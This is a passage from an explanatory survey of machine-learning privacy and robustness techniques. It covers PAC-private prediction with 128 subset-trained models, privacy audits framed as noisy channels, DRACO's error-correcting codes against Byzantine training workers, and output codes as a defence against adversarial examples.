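Later researchers made the simulation less computationally demanding and extended it to new uses. According to *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025), Sridhar and colleagues measured the variance in each direction separately and made algorithms' outputs more stable, which reduces the noise needed. For example, a clustering program may number the same clusters differently in each run, and a fixed order removes this needless variation. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) applies PAC privacy to database queries, *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies it to text generation, and *PAC to the Future* (2026) combines it with zero-knowledge proofs.

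A harder problem was how to answer a long series of queries when the attacker chooses each one after seeing the previous answers. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, solved it for classifiers:

1. Choose 128 subsets of the data so that each record is in exactly 64 of them, and train a model on each subset.
2. Secretly pick one of the models to answer all the queries.
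3. For each query, run all 128 models and add noise to the chosen model's answer according to how much the models disagree.
4. Release the class with the highest noisy score.
5. Calculate how likely an attacker would now consider each model to be the chosen one, and use these probabilities to set the noise for the next query.

Because of the last step, the total leakage is at most the sum of the queries' budgets. If all 128 models answer "cat", the answer leaks no information about which one is in use and needs no noise. But if a single model answers "dog" and the budget is 2⁻³² nats, the noise is thousands of times larger than the difference between the answers, so the released answer is almost equally likely to be "cat" or "dog".

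On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a model trained on half the data without noise was 95.8% accurate. With noise, and after a million queries, the results were:

| Budget per query (nats) | Accuracy | Proven limit on membership guesses | Best guesses in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹² | 88.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 2⁻¹⁶ | 87.9% | 100% | 64.9% |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 87.8% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 2⁻²⁴ | 87.8% | 67.1% | 50.5% |
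| 2⁻³² | 87.8% | 51.1% | 49.9% |

Reducing the budget below 2⁻¹⁶ hardly lowers accuracy, because almost any disagreement already produces a coin flip, while unanimous answers stay exact. The attacker in the test made optimal inferences from the answers but did not choose optimal queries, so an attacker with better queries might get closer to the proven limits.

Zhu and colleagues compare the last row to differential privacy with ε = 0.04 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which allows the same average success rate. The guarantees differ in rare cases. The leakage budget alone would let a system reveal Alice's membership with certainty once in about 3,000 runs, whereas this δ would allow it only once in 100,000.

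The theorem also assumes that the attacker learns about the chosen subset only from the answers. An attacker who knew all 128 subsets, and knew which of a dozen other people's records were in the chosen one, could usually identify the chosen subset and see whether it included Alice, without making any queries.

The system can answer only a limited number of queries, but its answers can be used to train a model without that limit. Zhu and colleagues used the system to label 210,000 public images, kept about 84,295 with the clearest answers, and trained a new model on them that was 91.9% accurate. Differentially private training that also used public images had already reached 94.7% at ε = 1, which was a weaker guarantee by their comparison.

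### Audits as noisy channels

In a privacy audit, the auditor sets the probability of including each canary in the training data, so there is no need to guess a distribution. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) treats the coin flip that decides whether to include each canary as a bit sent over a noisy channel. Training is the channel, and the auditor's guess about whether the canary was included is the received bit.

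Differential privacy limits how much information this channel can carry. At ε = ln 3 and δ = 0, each guess conveys at most 0.19 bits, the same amount as the randomly flipped committee vote.

Let B be one of the bits, B̂ the auditor's guess, e the error rate and u the most information that the privacy guarantee allows. With h(e) for the entropy of an event with probability e, Xiang and colleagues proved that

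1 − h(e) ≤ I(B; B̂) ≤ I(B; B̂ | all the other bits) ≤ u

An audit can detect the full privacy loss only if all four quantities are equal. The middle two differ whenever the guess also depends on other canaries, a problem Keinan and colleagues call interference, and a better attack cannot make them equal.

Auditing n canaries accurately in one run requires at least n independent sources of noise, and n must be large enough for reliable statistics. If an algorithm publishes 1,000 sums with separate noise, the auditor can give each of 1,000 canaries its own sum, but if it publishes a single noisy total, the auditor has to run the algorithm many times.

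For simple algorithms that met these conditions, Xiang and colleagues measured nearly all of the privacy loss. Their audit was also tight for Gaussian noise, probably because it uses f-DP instead of the single pair of ε and δ in Steinke and colleagues' audit, which was not tight there. On DP-SGD, the newer audit found more leakage than the earlier one, especially with only 1,000 canaries, but still less than the proven upper bound.

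It also detected a known mistake in a published variant of DP-SGD, which divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it instead of afterwards. With a batch size of 100, one example could then move the result up to 100 times as far as the noise was meant to hide. The earlier audit detected this mistake only when the claimed ε was small.

### Correcting wrong gradients

Error-correcting codes add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair it. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used them against Byzantine workers in distributed training. To tolerate one such worker, the coordinator gives the same examples to three workers. If they return 4, 4 and 100, the coordinator takes the majority answer, 4. With nine workers in three groups, the coordinator adds the three majority answers and gets exactly the sum that honest workers would have produced.

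Chen and colleagues proved that tolerating s Byzantine workers takes at least 2s + 1 copies of each gradient with any code, if the result must be exact. With one Byzantine worker, two copies are not enough, because the coordinator can't tell which is wrong. Two are enough if the worker merely fails to answer, which is the problem researchers first developed gradient codes to solve.

Honest workers in the same group return the same result, so an attacker can't hide among normal differences between honest updates, which is possible with the median or Krum. This works only if the honest workers' calculations match exactly. If the coordinator had to allow a tolerance, as in proof-of-learning, it might also let through small malicious changes.

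Even with the extra work, DRACO can be faster than robust averaging. With 45 workers, five of them malicious, a training step on a large image network took about 68 seconds with DRACO, 254 seconds with the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates), and 30 seconds with unprotected averaging. But the number of copies grows with the number of attackers. If 100 of 1,000 workers were malicious, each gradient would need 201 copies.

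DRACO also needs a coordinator that can give any example to any worker, which rules out federated learning. Checking Alice's update would mean sending her messages to at least two other phones. Even in a data centre, the code only ensures that workers compute the right gradients for their examples, which may be poisoned.

### Codes for class labels

Codes can also correct a classifier's own mistakes. The classifier's yes-or-no outputs are matched to the closest codeword, which is the pattern of correct answers for a class. Shi and colleagues' classifier does this with secret groups, though most such systems have no secret.

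Suppose there are 15 outputs and any two codewords differ in at least seven places, so the system can correct three errors. If each output is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, four or more are wrong only about 0.5% of the time. But the outputs are all computed from the same image and often share most of a network. An attacker can search for one small change to the image that causes four errors at once.

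In 2019, Verma and Swami proposed output codes as a defence against adversarial examples. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reported accuracy on adversarial examples up to 17.4 percentage points higher than theirs on CIFAR-10, even when the attacker knew the model. *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020) disputed the robustness of such networks, and the same year Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 13 defences, including Verma and Swami's. More recently, *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning the codewords. Longer or better codewords can correct more errors, but the 0.5% calculation would apply to an attacker only if fooling one output did not help to fool the others.
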